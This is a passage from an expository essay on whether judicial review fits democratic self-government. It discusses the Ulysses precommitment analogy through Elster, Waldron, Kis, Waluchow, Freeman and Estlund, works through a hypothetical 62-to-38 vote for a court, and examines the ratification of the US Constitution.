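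She also had someone outside herself to hold the money. A whole people has no such outsider, apart from international bodies with real power over it, such as the International Monetary Fund. Constitutions usually make change difficult rather than impossible, and people who are determined enough can act outside the constitution. *Parchment and Politics*, a *Harvard Law Review* article on why powerful politicians obey constitutional limits that get in their way, starts from the question of what could take the place of Ulysses' ropes. Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped to draft the French constitution of 1848, worried that tight restraints would enrage the French, and preferred to make orderly change easy.

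Elster's deepest doubt is whether anyone in a society has the right to give the order that Ulysses gave his crew. Even in a divided person, one part can usually plan for the whole. Educated elites once believed that they did this for society by restraining the passions of the majority. Elster thinks that no group has an inherent right to speak for everyone's long-term interest, and that groups claiming to do so are usually opportunistic and hypocritical.

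Elster does not give up the idea entirely. He describes the Hungarian assembly of 1989–90 as explicitly binding itself when it created a constitutional court that could strike down parliament's laws. Romania's assembly was more cautious in 1991 and allowed the constitutional court's decisions to be rescinded. But framers tend to guard against sudden passions, not against feelings they share and expect to keep. Elster says that Bulgaria's constitution of 1991 gave minorities the weakest protection of any new constitution in Eastern Europe because the majority in the assembly shared the country's strong feelings against Turks. If he is right, a people is least likely to vote for restraints where minorities most need them.

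Elster concludes that restraining passion, the most important reason for individuals to bind themselves, is the least important reason for a society to bind itself with a constitution. The most important is stability, which lets people plan and invest. That supports having a constitution that doesn't change with every election, but it doesn't by itself support giving judges the last word on laws about flags.

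### Changed minds and abstract words

Waldron thinks that even if a whole people voted to bind itself, later disputes about rights would be nothing like Ulysses at the mast. Suppose 60 per cent of voters approve a right to free speech, believing that it protects flag burning, and thirty years later 60 per cent think it does not. Opinion has shifted among people who disagreed all along, as reasonable people do, and the later voters are not drunk or bewitched. The mother could disown her midnight wish because it came from a craving, but there is no comparable reason to treat the earlier majority's opinion as the people's real opinion and the later majority's as temporary madness. Kis calls this the objection from disagreement.

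Peoples sometimes panic. After a terrorist attack, parliament might pass a law that most citizens regret within a year. Waldron answers that panics are short, so a rule that made parliament wait and vote again would deal with them without giving judges any power. Strong judicial review also goes well beyond laws passed in a panic, because judges can strike down a law that parliament debated calmly for years.

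Waldron's other objection concerns the crew. *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* compares Ulysses with a drinker who gives a friend her car keys at the start of a party and tells the friend not to return them. The friend can do this without any view of how the drinker should live. Judges who must decide what free speech covers are more like a friend whom the drinker has told to "keep me from doing anything unreasonable". That friend might take away her keys, her phone or her next drink, and would end up making her decisions for her. Kis calls this the objection from independent judgment.

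A constitution could meet this objection by being more exact. A clause saying that nobody may be punished for burning a flag would leave judges little to decide. But few people would want a bill of rights made only of such clauses, because its drafters could not foresee most cases. Exact clauses would also not answer the objection from disagreement, since later citizens might reasonably think they were wrong.

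### Kis's replacement for madness and exact orders

Kis accepts that Ulysses differs from a democratic people in both of these ways. He denies that this makes judicial review incompatible with self-government, because the same reasoning would condemn elected parliaments. Members of parliament are a tiny part of the citizenry, and most citizens may oppose a law that most members support. Members vote on their own convictions, not on orders from the voters. Rousseau concluded that people who let representatives make their laws have given themselves into servitude. Waldron disagrees, so Kis thinks Waldron needs a less demanding account of how people can hand over power and still govern themselves.

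Kis builds a model for constitutions by keeping the outline of the Ulysses story and changing the details. In the outline, someone gives power to a separate agent so that better decisions will prevail over worse ones, and keeps that agent under control. Ulysses' own decisions would have been worse because he would have been deranged, and he kept control by giving his crew exact orders. Kis thinks that a political community's decisions can be worse for other reasons, and that it can control its agent by other means.

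He replaces the sane self and the mad self with two procedures, one more likely than the other to reach correct decisions. This difference, which he calls "epistemic asymmetry", can exist even if everyone is always sane. People who choose the more reliable procedure need not know which mistakes it will prevent, whereas Ulysses knew exactly what he had to avoid.

Kis first applies this to parliaments. Condorcet's jury theorem seems to favour a direct vote of all the citizens, who far outnumber any parliament. But the theorem assumes that each voter stays more likely than not to be right as the group grows. In a huge electorate one person's vote almost never changes the result, so she has little reason to study tax law, and the resulting ignorance can lead many people to make the same error. For example, taxpayers who cannot see the full cost of public services tend to demand more of them than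 they otherwise would. Even a slight tendency to err matters in a large group, because if ten million voters judged independently and each was right 49.9 per cent of the time, the majority would almost certainly be wrong.

Members of parliament have better reasons than ordinary voters to inform themselves, because it is their job and their votes quite often matter. They also have public money for expert advice. A few hundred members can hold an orderly debate, which millions of voters cannot. Members who want to win the next election also have to listen to groups outside their usual supporters.

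Kis still has to explain why the decisions of a more reliable procedure belong to the people, as the order to the crew belonged to Ulysses. He answers that a community governs itself to the extent that it treats its members as equals. If it treats some as inferiors, they are merely subjects of the rest. A procedure that better avoids such treatment therefore makes the community's decisions more fully its own, even when its members disagree about them.

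This would not be enough if the agent could do as it liked. Kis imagines a voting machine that at random times counts every yes vote as a no and every no vote as a yes. The machine treats every voter alike, and no single vote was likely to decide the result anyway, but the voters would rightly feel insulted. Votes should never count against what the voters intended. Yet elections can have that effect. If someone votes for a party because it promises to repeal the flag law, and its members honestly change their minds once they are in office, her vote has helped to keep the law.

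Exact orders would prevent this, but they would also stop members from using the better information for which voters chose them. Kis therefore replaces orders given beforehand with control afterwards. Citizens can either remove the people who made a decision or overrule the decision itself. With parliaments they mostly use removal. Elections are regular, and the threat of losing one makes members pay attention to newspapers, protests and letters between votes.

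The same threat creates the problem that courts are supposed to solve. A party may know that a popular law treats a minority unjustly and still vote for it, because it honestly believes that the other party would do greater harm in office. Kis thinks citizens can live with occasional policy mistakes made this way, but a person whose rights the law violates has a serious complaint. Judges do not face elections, so they have no such reason to give in. They must also hear anyone with a proper claim, however few votes her group has, and answer her arguments.

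Since removal would bring back the electoral pressure, Kis relies on overruling to control courts. His account of the three cases can be set side by side:

| Who receives power | Reason for handing it over | Means of control |
|---|---|---|
| Ulysses' crew | The song will derange him | Exact orders beforehand |
| Parliament | Members are better informed and can debate properly | Removal at the next election |
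| Constitutional court | Judges do not need to please voters | Overruling by constitutional amendment |

The original vote matters much less in Kis's model than Ulysses's order does in the story. In the model, a court is compatible with self-government if it makes unequal treatment less likely and the community can overrule it. Neither condition requires a referendum. This makes it easier to account for citizens born after the founding, because they can take part in overruling the court and do not have to pretend that they gave the original order. The model gives less support to the ratification reply, because a court that no electorate ever approved could meet both conditions.

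### Disputed reliability and difficult amendments

Citizens disagree about who reasons best about rights, just as they disagree about flags. Waldron concludes that they cannot jointly follow an instruction to give power to whoever is most likely to be right.

Kis can reply that people can have evidence about a procedure without agreeing on which of its decisions were correct. Football fans can know that a referee who has bet on the match is less trustworthy than one who has not, even if they never agree on whether the last goal should have counted. Kis's points about information, incentives and debate are evidence of this kind.

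But the evidence is mixed. Kis praised elections for making members of parliament listen to distant groups, and he admits that judges lack that incentive. Informed people who compare the two institutions also reach opposite conclusions. In *Constitutionalism, Judicial Supremacy, and Judicial Review* (2009), the American philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma contrasts the slogans he hears in Congress with the reasoned disagreements in Supreme Court opinions. He finds it about as obvious as anything could be that the Court's debates are better. Waldron's comparison, on abortion, favoured the politicians. Each man chose examples that suited his case, and Kis says the question needs systematic testing over long periods and across many democracies.

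Until someone does that work, Kis's model shows only that a community has a reason to adopt judicial review if courts are more reliable. Kis says that people who lose under an inferior procedure have grounds to suspect that the majority kept it for its own advantage. A citizen who reasonably thinks that courts are not more reliable could, on the same grounds, suspect those who voted for judicial review.

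Waldron can also accept the comparison with parliaments, granting that self-government does not require exact orders, and still prefer parliaments because citizens control them much more closely than courts. A bare majority can replace a parliament's members every few years. Whether citizens have anything like that power over judges depends on how hard the constitution is to amend.

Kis says that amendment should be "quite difficult", but still possible for a broad and lasting coalition in the legislature that is backed by strong and sustained public opposition to a ruling. He gives no figure. He thinks that control over the courts can work even if successful amendments are rare, because courts cannot start cases themselves and review only a small part of the law.

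He also describes a softer kind of influence. After the court strikes down the flag law, parliament might pass a narrower one that bans burning flags only at military funerals. Some judges may change their minds, or legislators may come to accept the ruling, and the exchange can go on for years. This exchange works well when the judges object to the details of a law. If five of the nine judges believe that every ban on flag burning violates free speech, redrafting will achieve nothing until one of them changes her mind or leaves.

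So a good deal depends on the rules for amendment, which Kis wants both to protect the minority and to leave the community in control. These aims are hard to combine. If parliament can easily overrule the court, a party that fears the voters will do so, and the minority will lose the protection that justified the court. Making it very hard to overrule the court keeps the minority safer, but the community loses control. Elster faces the same difficulty with central banks. He suggests letting a large majority in the legislature dismiss a bank's board, in case its members turn out to be disastrously rigid.

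Requiring a large majority to remove a court's power can make that power harder to take away than it was to grant. Elster notes that constitutions usually come into force by a simple majority, though most of them require more than that for amendments. Suppose that 60 per cent of voters created the court and that removing its power takes two-thirds. If all of the original supporters turn against the court and all of the original opponents come to like it, the 60 per cent who gave the power cannot take it back. They have less control over the court's power than the mother had over her money, since she could have it on Monday.

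Kis could reply that control stays with the community as a whole, not with the majority that voted for the court. That is reasonable if opposition to a ruling is shallow or brief. It is much less convincing if 60 per cent of citizens oppose the ruling for thirty years, through many elections and much public argument. They have shown all the persistence that Kis asks for, but the remaining 40 per cent can still stop them, so control belongs to the side that prefers things as they are.

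Some countries can amend their constitutions with almost no difficulty, while others cannot amend certain parts at all. According to Elster, India's parliament has regularly responded to adverse rulings by amending the constitution, which he regards as lawful but contrary to the spirit of constitutional government. Germany's constitution protects certain basic principles from amendment, and its constitutional court can strike down amendments that violate them. German citizens have no ordinary constitutional way to overrule the court on those principles, and Kis's defence does not cover this case.

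How hard a clause should be to amend may also depend on what it protects. According to *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments*, entrenching economic policies and cultural traditions is more problematic than entrenching the democratic process and rights that ensure respect for individuals. This would make Elster's property clause harder to defend than a right to vote. The distinction helps less with flag burning, because citizens disagree about whether respect for individuals requires that right.

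### A charter that grows

The Canadian philosopher Wil Waluchow thinks that both sides have misunderstood what people do when they adopt a charter of rights. Waldron describes these people as sure of their own principles and distrustful of everyone else. Waluchow (2005), in *Constitutions as Living Trees*, sees them as humble. In his view, they know that they will have to judge new cases with incomplete evidence, vague concepts and biases from their upbringing, so they welcome a second look at their laws by people who carry fewer of these burdens. The article's subtitle, *An Idiot Defends*, answers Waldron's rudeness about people who take the Ulysses story seriously, and Waluchow insists that there is "considerable truth" in the metaphor.

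Waluchow's own metaphor is a living tree. The judges used it to describe Canada's constitution in *Edwards v. Canada*, the case that established that women could sit in the Canadian Senate. In Waluchow's view, judges develop the meaning of a charter's words case by case, as they have long developed the common law on contracts and negligence, rather than finding fixed answers in them. They also remain free to correct earlier mistakes. By the time he wrote, courts in several Canadian provinces had held that the charter's guarantee of equality required opening civil marriage to same-sex couples.

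Waluchow's account avoids much of what Waldron objects to in the Ulysses story, because the founders do not claim to have been saner than their descendants and the judges do not pretend to be following exact orders. But it weakens the link between the voters and the rulings. If the voters approved only abstract words and a method for developing them, a ruling on marriage a generation later is not their decision in any ordinary sense. Waluchow's founders deliberately act like the drinker who asks a friend to keep her from doing anything unreasonable.

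Waluchow developed the comparison with the common law in a later book, which Himma examines. Waluchow argues that nobody thinks it undemocratic for unelected judges to develop the law of contract, so it should not be undemocratic for them to develop the law of rights. Himma replies, much as Charles said of regulatory agencies, that the legislature can take back judges' power over contracts by passing a statute. Many American states did so when they replaced the common law of sales with legislation. Judges may reason about rights in the same way as contracts, but the legislature cannot overrule their decisions about rights with an ordinary statute.

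Waluchow often says that judicial review need not give courts the last word. Their rulings could be advisory, or the legislature could have an override like Canada's, which lasts five years per use and can be renewed. Himma replies that a defence of advisory review does not answer Waldron's argument, which concerns only strong judicial review. He adds that Waluchow's best argument does not fit its modest conclusion. That argument, which Himma finds persuasive, is that judges are more likely than politicians to be right about rights because they are free of party pressure and have to publish their reasons. Himma asks why, if so, the question should go back to the politicians.

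A good answer to Himma's question is that people often want a second opinion from someone who knows more than they do without wanting to be bound by it. A patient may think her doctor is more likely than she is to be right about an operation, and still keep the right to refuse. She gives up some accuracy to keep control of her life. A legislature could treat a court the same way, and explain its reasons publicly whenever it departed from the court's advice. But if we accept this answer, we concede that having the final say is worth something even to people who are more likely to be wrong, which is much of what Waldron claims.

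Waluchow also argues against Waldron that if people disagree about everything, they disagree about whether citizens have a right to take part in every decision about rights, so Waldron cannot just assume this right. Waluchow compares doing so to arguing in a circle. Himma thinks the charge fails because Waldron addresses readers who already believe in some right of participation and shows them what follows from it. Every moral argument has to start from something that somebody disputes. Kis could defend his premise that courts are more reliable in the same way, but fewer of his opponents would share it.

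Humility is also a reason for caution about the vote itself. People who doubt their judgment about flags and marriage should also have some doubt about their judgment of courts, including their guess that judges carry fewer burdens than they do. Giving a court power that a simple majority could later withdraw would fit those doubts better than adopting a clause that two-thirds of their grandchildren must agree to remove, which suggests much more confidence. Canada's override, though rarely used, lets a legislature that doubts a particular ruling act on those doubts by ordinary vote.

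## Citizens who disagree about whether to adopt judicial review

In a hypothetical new community, all 100 adults meet in one hall to vote on their laws. Before they pass any, they have to decide who will have the last word when someone complains that a law violates her rights. One proposal leaves these disputes to the assembly of all 100. The other gives them to a court of nine judges, chosen from the citizens, whose rulings stand unless 75 people vote to amend the constitution. After a long debate, 62 vote for the court and 38 against it.

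This vote is close to the best case for the ratification reply. The ballot paper said plainly who would decide, so nobody can object that the voters approved only a list of abstract rights. Everyone voted in good faith, and the same people will live under the result. But the voters disagreed, and the comparison with Ulysses doesn't account for that, because he was binding only himself and didn't have to outvote anyone.

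### Freeman's sovereign citizens

The 100 citizens start where Freeman's account does, with no institutions and the constituent power to create them. For Freeman, democracy is a form of sovereignty before it is a form of government.

On this view, the right to vote in the assembly derives from a more basic equality. Freeman describes political rights as "an extension of the equal freedom" that sovereign citizens already have (quoted in Hudes 2020, *The Democratic Nature of Judicial Review*, an undergraduate thesis comparing Freeman with Waldron). Their equal standing also includes other basic rights, so an assembly could let everyone vote and still damage some people's equality, for example by forbidding the members of one church to meet.

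Freeman thinks this is why people writing a constitution could choose judicial review as a shared commitment to one another's equal status. He contrasts this with the argument of Alexander Hamilton, a framer of the US Constitution, who appealed to the separation of powers and the nature of judicial authority. If equal citizens gave judges their power, a critic cannot simply assume that a court is undemocratic.

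How much the citizens should fear their own assembly depends partly on why people vote as they do. Hudes points out that Freeman expects people to vote partly for their own interests, whereas Waldron treats votes as opinions about rights. Her example is school segregation in Kansas, which the US Supreme Court held unconstitutional in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954). But Waldron's argument assumes a society committed to everyone's rights, as the 100 citizens are. They may still misjudge one another's situations, so Freeman's reason for wanting a court applies to them, though less strongly.

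### What citizens could choose and what these citizens chose

Freeman's conclusion is about what free and equal people *could* choose, so he does not need to show that anyone ever held a vote. If equals could sensibly give themselves a court with the power of judicial review, then having one is compatible with their equality, even in a country where judges acquired that power by custom. The actual votes of the 62 therefore play no part in his argument.

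This lets the argument cover many countries, but it also limits what the argument can prove. Free and equal people could instead leave disputes about rights to the assembly, as the 38 wanted, and Freeman himself thinks judicial review is appropriate only under certain conditions. So he can show that choosing the court was permissible, but choosing the assembly may have been permissible too, and the community still needs a way to decide between them.

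*Disagreement and the Constitution of Democracy* (2009) describes a strategy for defending judicial review that treats the constitution as a product of real popular sovereignty. The people meet in a constitutional assembly and decide which institutions will best carry out their ideals. A defender of judicial review could combine this strategy with Freeman's argument, using Freeman to show that equals may set up a court and an actual vote to show that these citizens did so.

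The combination still does little to justify the court to the 38 who voted against it. Telling them that they could have chosen it is awkward, because they were asked and said no. Similarly, a doctor may operate on an unconscious patient because she would probably agree, but not on a patient who is awake and has just refused.

Freeman could answer that no community can work like this, since thieves do not escape the law against theft by refusing to consent to it. But the weight of a refusal depends on how good the reason for it is, and the 38 refuse because they think the assembly would protect rights at least as well as the court and would leave everyone a vote. In the example, this opinion is reasonable by stipulation, and nothing in the idea of free and equal persons shows that it is wrong.

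### What the majority can say to the 38

Waldron (1994) replied to Freeman in *Freeman's defense of Judicial Review*, which González-Ricoy lists among Waldron's criticisms of the idea that constitutional rights are a people's own democratic precommitment. Waldron's point that adopting a right does not settle what it requires also applies to Freeman's citizens. All 100 could keep their promise to respect one another's equal status and still disagree about what the promise involves.

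Suppose that twenty years later 70 of the 100 favour a law against racist insults in public, while 30 think it would violate free speech. The assembly passes the law, and the court strikes it down by five votes to four. The 70 need five more votes to amend the constitution.

The court won the vote 62 to 38, so at least 32 of the 70 must have voted for it and at least eight against. Those 32 have a weak complaint, because they wanted a court that could overrule the assembly on questions like this one. The eight said from the start that the assembly should decide, so the majority needs a different answer for them.

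Citizens had an equal vote on whether to have a court, but if the court has ruled on fifty questions since then, they have had one equal vote where they might have had fifty-one. The founding vote explains how the court got its power, but not why five people's opinion about racist insults should count for more than the opinion of seventy.

The 62 gave up their votes too, but the arrangement still doesn't treat everyone alike, because the nine citizens who are judges keep a say. Even without the judges, equality alone would not satisfy Waldron. The subjects of an elected dictator are equal in having no say, but Waldron's principle gives each person "the greatest say possible compatible with an equal say" for everyone else.

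Defenders of courts sometimes reply that citizens can also take part in government by bringing lawsuits. Waldron agrees that one should judge all the ways of taking part together. But he objects that political equality does not govern lawsuits, and that people tend to bring them when they want their views to carry more weight than elections would give them. Lawsuits are of little use to the eight in any case, because a person whom the law punished could ask the court to strike it down, but people who merely want the law have no obvious lawsuit to bring.

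Another reply is that citizens who leave a ruling in place have tacitly accepted it, since they could amend the constitution. But in this example, the ruling survives even though 70 out of 100 people reject it. As Waldron says, this reply treats the court's decision as the starting point and requires its opponents to find a supermajority to change it. If the eight ask why they should need a supermajority, the only answer is that the court has ruled, but they were questioning the court's authority to rule.

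One of Waldron's own arguments seems to count against the 38. Waldron replies to people who fear the tyranny of the majority that losing a vote is not in itself an injury. He distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights the vote is about. A man who supports abortion rights, for example, may be in the losing minority without being one of the women whose rights are at stake. Perhaps, then, the 38 merely lost a vote. But the founding vote was about who would vote later, so it concerned every citizen's right to take part. If Waldron is correct that people have such a right, the 38 lost something that belonged to them as well as the vote.

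The 38 can believe that the community should not have created the court and also that, since it did, officials should respect its rulings. The British philosopher Richard Wollheim noticed that a democrat who loses a vote seems to hold a similar pair of beliefs, that the policy ought not to become law and that it ought to, because the majority chose it. Waldron thinks this happens to anyone who has views about both fair procedures and good decisions.

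### Voting on how to vote

The citizens might also have disagreed about how large a majority the founding vote needed. Suppose 55 of them think a simple majority should be enough to create a court, while 45 think such an important step should take two-thirds. The 55 win if this disagreement is settled by simple majority, but they are twelve votes short if settling it takes two-thirds. Each rule favours its own supporters, and another vote on which rule to use would raise the same question about how large a majority it needed.

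The American political philosopher Thomas Christiano raised this as an objection to Waldron in *Waldron on law and disagreement* (2000). He argues that if people disagree at every stage, and each dispute needs a higher procedure to resolve it, they will be "unable to stop the regress of procedures".

Waldron replies that Christiano has not shown that the regress does any harm. People need a procedure whether or not they agree on one, so they have to think about what makes procedures fair. Although they will disagree about this too, neither side is entitled to skip the question and impose its view of free speech. This is a good answer to someone who wants to do without procedures, but it helps the 100 citizens less, because they need to know which procedure to use.

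Majority rule would be a natural way to settle whether to adopt judicial review if it were neutral. Waldron suggested in *Law and Disagreement* that it is close to neutral. People disagree about which laws treat everyone with respect, so a society cannot use any of their fuller accounts of equal respect to choose a procedure. It has to rely on the minimal idea that everyone's view should carry the same weight, and he suspected that only majority decision fits that idea.

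Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, calls this a non sequitur. In his view, majority rule is one disputed account of equal respect, and almost everybody rejects its unrestricted form. Many people, including the 62, value majority rule only in combination with rights that courts enforce, so majority rule without the courts is not something they already accept.

According to Eisgruber, Waldron later admits that majority rule is not neutral, and says that people choosing a procedure are in a "legitimacy-free zone" where they must go by what they can get away with. This would undermine the ratification reply, because a founding vote without legitimacy would have none to pass on to the court. Eisgruber finds the conclusion depressing and unnecessary, because a controversial principle may still be the best one, and people can argue for it on its merits.

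Zurn notes in *Deliberative Democracy and Constitutional Review* that even the strictest believer in procedures recommends a particular one because it serves some value, such as equality or autonomy. So the regress must end with a reason, which no further vote can replace. Waldron's reason is that people deserve respect as equals, which explains well why the community counted each citizen once in the founding vote. But the 38 can appeal to the same reason twenty years later. If their equal standing made the founding vote fair, it also supports their claim to a vote on racist insults.

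### Reasonable objections to majority rule

Christiano also objects that if people reasonably disagree about everything, they reasonably disagree about Waldron's own account of legitimacy. The American philosopher David Estlund turns this into a contradiction. Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, finds three claims in Waldron's book, though he admits that Waldron never states the first two outright:

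1. Political power is illegitimate unless it has a basis to which nobody can reasonably object.
2. People can reasonably object to any view about what fairness, justice or legitimacy requires.
3. Decisions are legitimate if a fair process of debate and majority voting produces them.

The first two claims together imply that no government is legitimate, a position philosophers call anarchism. So Waldron has to give up at least one of the three claims.

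Suppose 62 of the 100 citizens vote for the court and 38 for the assembly. If any reasonable objection to an institution makes its power illegitimate, the court's power is illegitimate, because the 38 reasonably object to it. But if 62 had voted for the assembly and 38 for the court, the losers would have had reasonable objections to the assembly, and its power would have been illegitimate too. On this view, then, the 38 citizens' objections to the court give nobody a reason to prefer the assembly.

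At a conference in 1999, Waldron proposed to limit the first claim. A person would have a duty to obey laws only if the state could justify them to her, but the state could enforce them without such a justification. Estlund answers that the state could then have enforced the best laws from the beginning, with no need for majority voting. He thinks the first claim rests on the idea that nobody is anyone else's boss, which should limit the use of force as much as the duty to obey. Waldron's proposal would also do little to help the 38, because the community could hold them to the court's rulings even though they might have no duty to accept them.

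Estlund himself suggests a better reply, which is to weaken the second claim. Waldron could say that people reasonably disagree about almost everything, but that it is unreasonable to deny that a fair democratic process should settle their disagreements. Christiano objects to this too, because if Waldron may treat some sincere disagreement as unreasonable, he has not refuted opponents who say the same about some disagreement over justice. The 62 might then say that nobody can reasonably reject their court.

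But they would have more to prove than Waldron does. A citizen who accepts the assembly has to believe that the others are her equals and that the community needs a way to decide. To accept the court, she must also believe that nine judges will protect people's equality better than the assembly would, and well-informed people disagree about that. Estlund similarly says that people could all accept a democratic standard and still reasonably doubt that a court would apply it better than a majority.

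Waldron can add, as he later argued, that legitimacy is partly comparative. He then needs to show only that majority rule can be justified to the losers better than its rivals can, even if some people reasonably reject it. This is probably his best defence, but it means that the 38 can no longer show that the court is illegitimate merely by having a reasonable objection. They have to show that the assembly would have treated everyone better.

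### Tossing a coin

Estlund also asks why the community should not toss a coin if fairness is what matters. A coin toss favours nobody, and Charles used its fairness to defend courts. Waldron answers that majority rule gives each person a greater chance of determining the result than a lottery that picks one person's view at random.

Arithmetic supports his claim. If there are 101 voters, to avoid ties, and each is equally likely to vote either way, one person's vote decides the result only if the other 100 split evenly. The chance of that is C(100, 50) / 2^100, or about 8 per cent, where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 people out of 100. If the community draws one ballot from a hat instead, each person has a 1 in 101 chance of deciding the result, or about 1 per cent. If it tosses a coin, nobody has any chance of deciding the result.

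Estlund accepts the calculation but asks why a larger equal chance should be fairer than a smaller one. He adds that a person's chance of casting the deciding vote rises as the group shrinks, so Waldron's principle would favour very small legislatures. On the same assumptions, each member of a body of nine has about a 27 per cent chance of casting the deciding vote.

Waldron can answer the point about small legislatures, because his principle concerns every citizen's say. The nine judges have their 27 per cent only because the other 91 citizens have nothing. Elected legislatures also exclude most people. Eisgruber observes that 535 members of Congress vote on behalf of more than 260 million Americans, and he concludes that the choice between courts and legislatures depends on how well each represents the people in practice. Waldron would have to rely on elections to answer this in a real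 country, but in the example the 100 citizens vote on their laws in person.

Estlund's question about fairness is harder. The 38 complain that they have less say than everyone could have had. If citizens with equal say are no better off when each has more of it, the only unfairness left is the judges' extra power. The community could remove that by replacing the judges with a coin toss, which hardly anyone would consider an improvement.

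Waldron should reply that respect involves more than equal chances. He criticises Dworkin for valuing political participation because of its good effects, such as reassuring people that they belong, and compares this to a headmaster listing the advantages of a school council. A citizen who demands a say wants the others to treat her judgment as one that counts. A coin toss ignores everyone's judgment, so it shows people equal respect but little of it. This is a reason to prefer voting to a coin toss, and the same respect is missing when a court settles a question on which 91 citizens have opinions but no vote.

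Estlund prefers the explanation that large and varied groups tend to reach better decisions when they deliberate. Like Kis, he thinks people can judge how reliable a procedure is without agreeing on which of its decisions are right. But then the 62 can say they chose the court because judges are more reliable. Estlund responds that people may reasonably doubt the moral expertise of any proposed elite, even if they trust a large and varied assembly, but this doubt is what divided the 38 from the 62.

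### Raising the number of votes required

If a simple majority is not enough to answer the 38, the community could require more votes before it creates a court. The effects on a community of 100 are easy to work out:

| Votes needed to create the court | Result with 62 in favour | Fewest opponents who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Passes | 50 |
| 67 | Fails | 34 |
| 100 | Fails | 1 |

The proposal would have fallen five votes short under a two-thirds rule, which would have spared the 38. But that rule allows 34 opponents to defeat 66 supporters, so a vote against the court counts for nearly twice as much as a vote for it. The 62 also acted in good faith and could fairly ask why their opinion deserved less weight.

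The 38 might answer that a court so hard to overrule should also be hard to create. But the community could remove that imbalance just as well by letting 51 people take back the court's power. That would give the 38 a fair chance to reverse their defeat without giving anyone's vote extra weight.

Some theories of constitution-making require more than a bare majority. According to González-Ricoy, the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman thinks that constitutional rights get their legitimacy from deeply engaged citizens who debate at length and reach a wide consensus. A vote of 62 to 38 probably falls short of that. Wider agreement would leave fewer people with a complaint, but the complaint would be the same, because the ten on the losing side of a 90 to 10 vote would lose exactly what the 38 lost.

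A high threshold also requires a default for when no proposal reaches it. An existing state can keep its current constitution, but the 100 citizens don't have one yet. If the court and the assembly each need 67 votes, neither proposal passes, and nobody has the authority to settle disputes about rights. If the assembly wins by default, someone must already have decided that supporters of the court should carry the burden of persuasion. The citizens could reasonably disagree about that decision too, which restarts the regress.

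Requiring unanimity would remove the complaint, because nobody would live under a court she had voted against, but it would also let one person block the other 99. Since these citizens disagree in good faith about who should decide questions of rights, they would almost certainly never all agree on a court or anything else, and whoever was happiest with the default would get her way without persuading anyone. If all 100 did vote for the court, the 70 would still lack an equal say on racist insults twenty years later, although each of them would have voted to give it up.

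## The United States Constitution and the generations that did not vote on it

All 100 citizens in the hall had a vote, and their ballot named the court. Americans who say that "We the People" gave the Supreme Court its power rely on the vote to ratify the Constitution between 1787 and 1790, but the text ratified then does not mention judicial review. Most people living in the country at the time had no part in that vote, and neither did anyone alive today.

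### What the states approved

Delegates drafted the Constitution in Philadelphia in the summer of 1787. They sent it to the thirteen states, where voters elected special conventions to accept or reject it, and approval by nine conventions would bring it into force among those nine. Some states agreed quickly and unanimously, but five conventions approved it only narrowly:

| Convention | For | Against | Fewest changed votes that would have denied it a majority |
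|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, February 1788 | 187 | 168 | 10 |
| New Hampshire, June 1788 | 57 | 47 | 5 |
| Virginia, June 1788 | 89 | 79 | 5 |
| New York, July 1788 | 30 | 27 | 2 |
| Rhode Island, May 1790 | 34 | 32 | 1 |

Rhode Island was the only state to put the Constitution directly to its voters. In March 1788 its town meetings rejected it by about 2,700 to 237, although many supporters boycotted the vote. The state's convention ratified it under pressure two years later, after the US Senate had voted to cut off trade with Rhode Island.

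The first census, in 1790, counted about 3.9 million people, of whom roughly 700,000 were enslaved and had no vote. Hardly any women could vote, and most states required men to own property or pay taxes. The historian Charles Beard estimated in 1913 that about three-quarters of adult men took no part in choosing the conventions, because the rules barred them or they stayed at home. The electorate was still wide for the eighteenth century, but that does not answer the objection an enslaved woman in Virginia could make. The 38 citizens who opposed the court in the hall had at least lost a fair vote, while she had no vote on a text that protected the slave trade until 1808.

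The conventions also had to take the text more or less as it stood. New York's delegates wanted a second national convention to consider changes. James Madison, who had done much to shape the Constitution, warned Thomas Jefferson that another convention would "terminate in discord", according to the website Teaching American History.

The text also lacked a bill of rights. The Jack Miller Center's *The Constitutional Convention* observes that Madison's notes record the Philadelphia convention's decision to leave one out but little of the reasoning. Congress proposed amendments in 1789, and by December 1791 enough states had approved the ten now known as the Bill of Rights, this time through their legislatures rather than specially elected conventions. So when the voters of 1787 and 1788 voted, they had not seen the guarantee of free speech that American judges rely on when they rule on flag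 burning.

### Hamilton and Brutus on the power of judges

Article III of the Constitution gives federal courts "the judicial Power" over cases that arise under the Constitution, and Article VI makes the Constitution the supreme law of the land. Neither article says that a court may refuse to apply an act of Congress.

In *Federalist* No. 78, one of a series of essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution, Hamilton argued that it implied the power of judicial review. He reasoned that the Constitution expresses the will of the people, while a statute expresses only the will of their agents in Congress. Judges have to apply the law, and when a statute conflicts with the Constitution, they must follow the Constitution because it is the higher law. He wrote that this does not place judges above legislators, because it supposes only that "the power of the people is superior to both". His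 essay is an early version of the ratification reply.

Hamilton's examples were fairly definite prohibitions, such as the ban on punishing people under laws passed after they acted. These leave judges little to decide, as a constitutional ban on nuclear power stations would, but much of the Constitution is far vaguer.

A New York opponent of ratification, writing as "Brutus", had already attacked this weak point. Brutus predicted that judges would interpret the Constitution by its "reason and spirit" as well as its words, and that nobody could correct them. English judges, like American ones, kept their posts during good behaviour, but Parliament could change the law they had applied. American judges would have "no power above them". If they abused their position, Brutus thought, the people could stop them only "with a high hand and an outstretched arm", by which he meant force.

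Brutus expected the judges to side with Congress and help it absorb the powers of the states, so courts striking down popular laws were not his main worry. But he also complained, before the vote in his own state, that the people could not overrule the judges, and this complaint is close to Waldron's.

So the power was no secret. James Wilson told Pennsylvania's convention that judges would declare an unconstitutional act of Congress void, and speakers in Connecticut and Virginia said much the same. But the fullest arguments came late. Brutus began his essays on the judges at the end of January 1788, when five states had already ratified, and *Federalist* No. 78 appeared in late May, when eight had. A well-informed delegate in New York could have known that a vote for the Constitution was probably a vote for some kind of judicial review. But he was also voting on taxes, the army, trade and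 the presidency, and he could not accept those and reject the court's power. Even a delegate's vote was therefore a much weaker endorsement of judicial review than a vote for a ballot measure that stated the power plainly.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Hamilton also said that the people's decision would bind them all until they changed the Constitution by "some solemn and authoritative act". Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, came to a very different conclusion.

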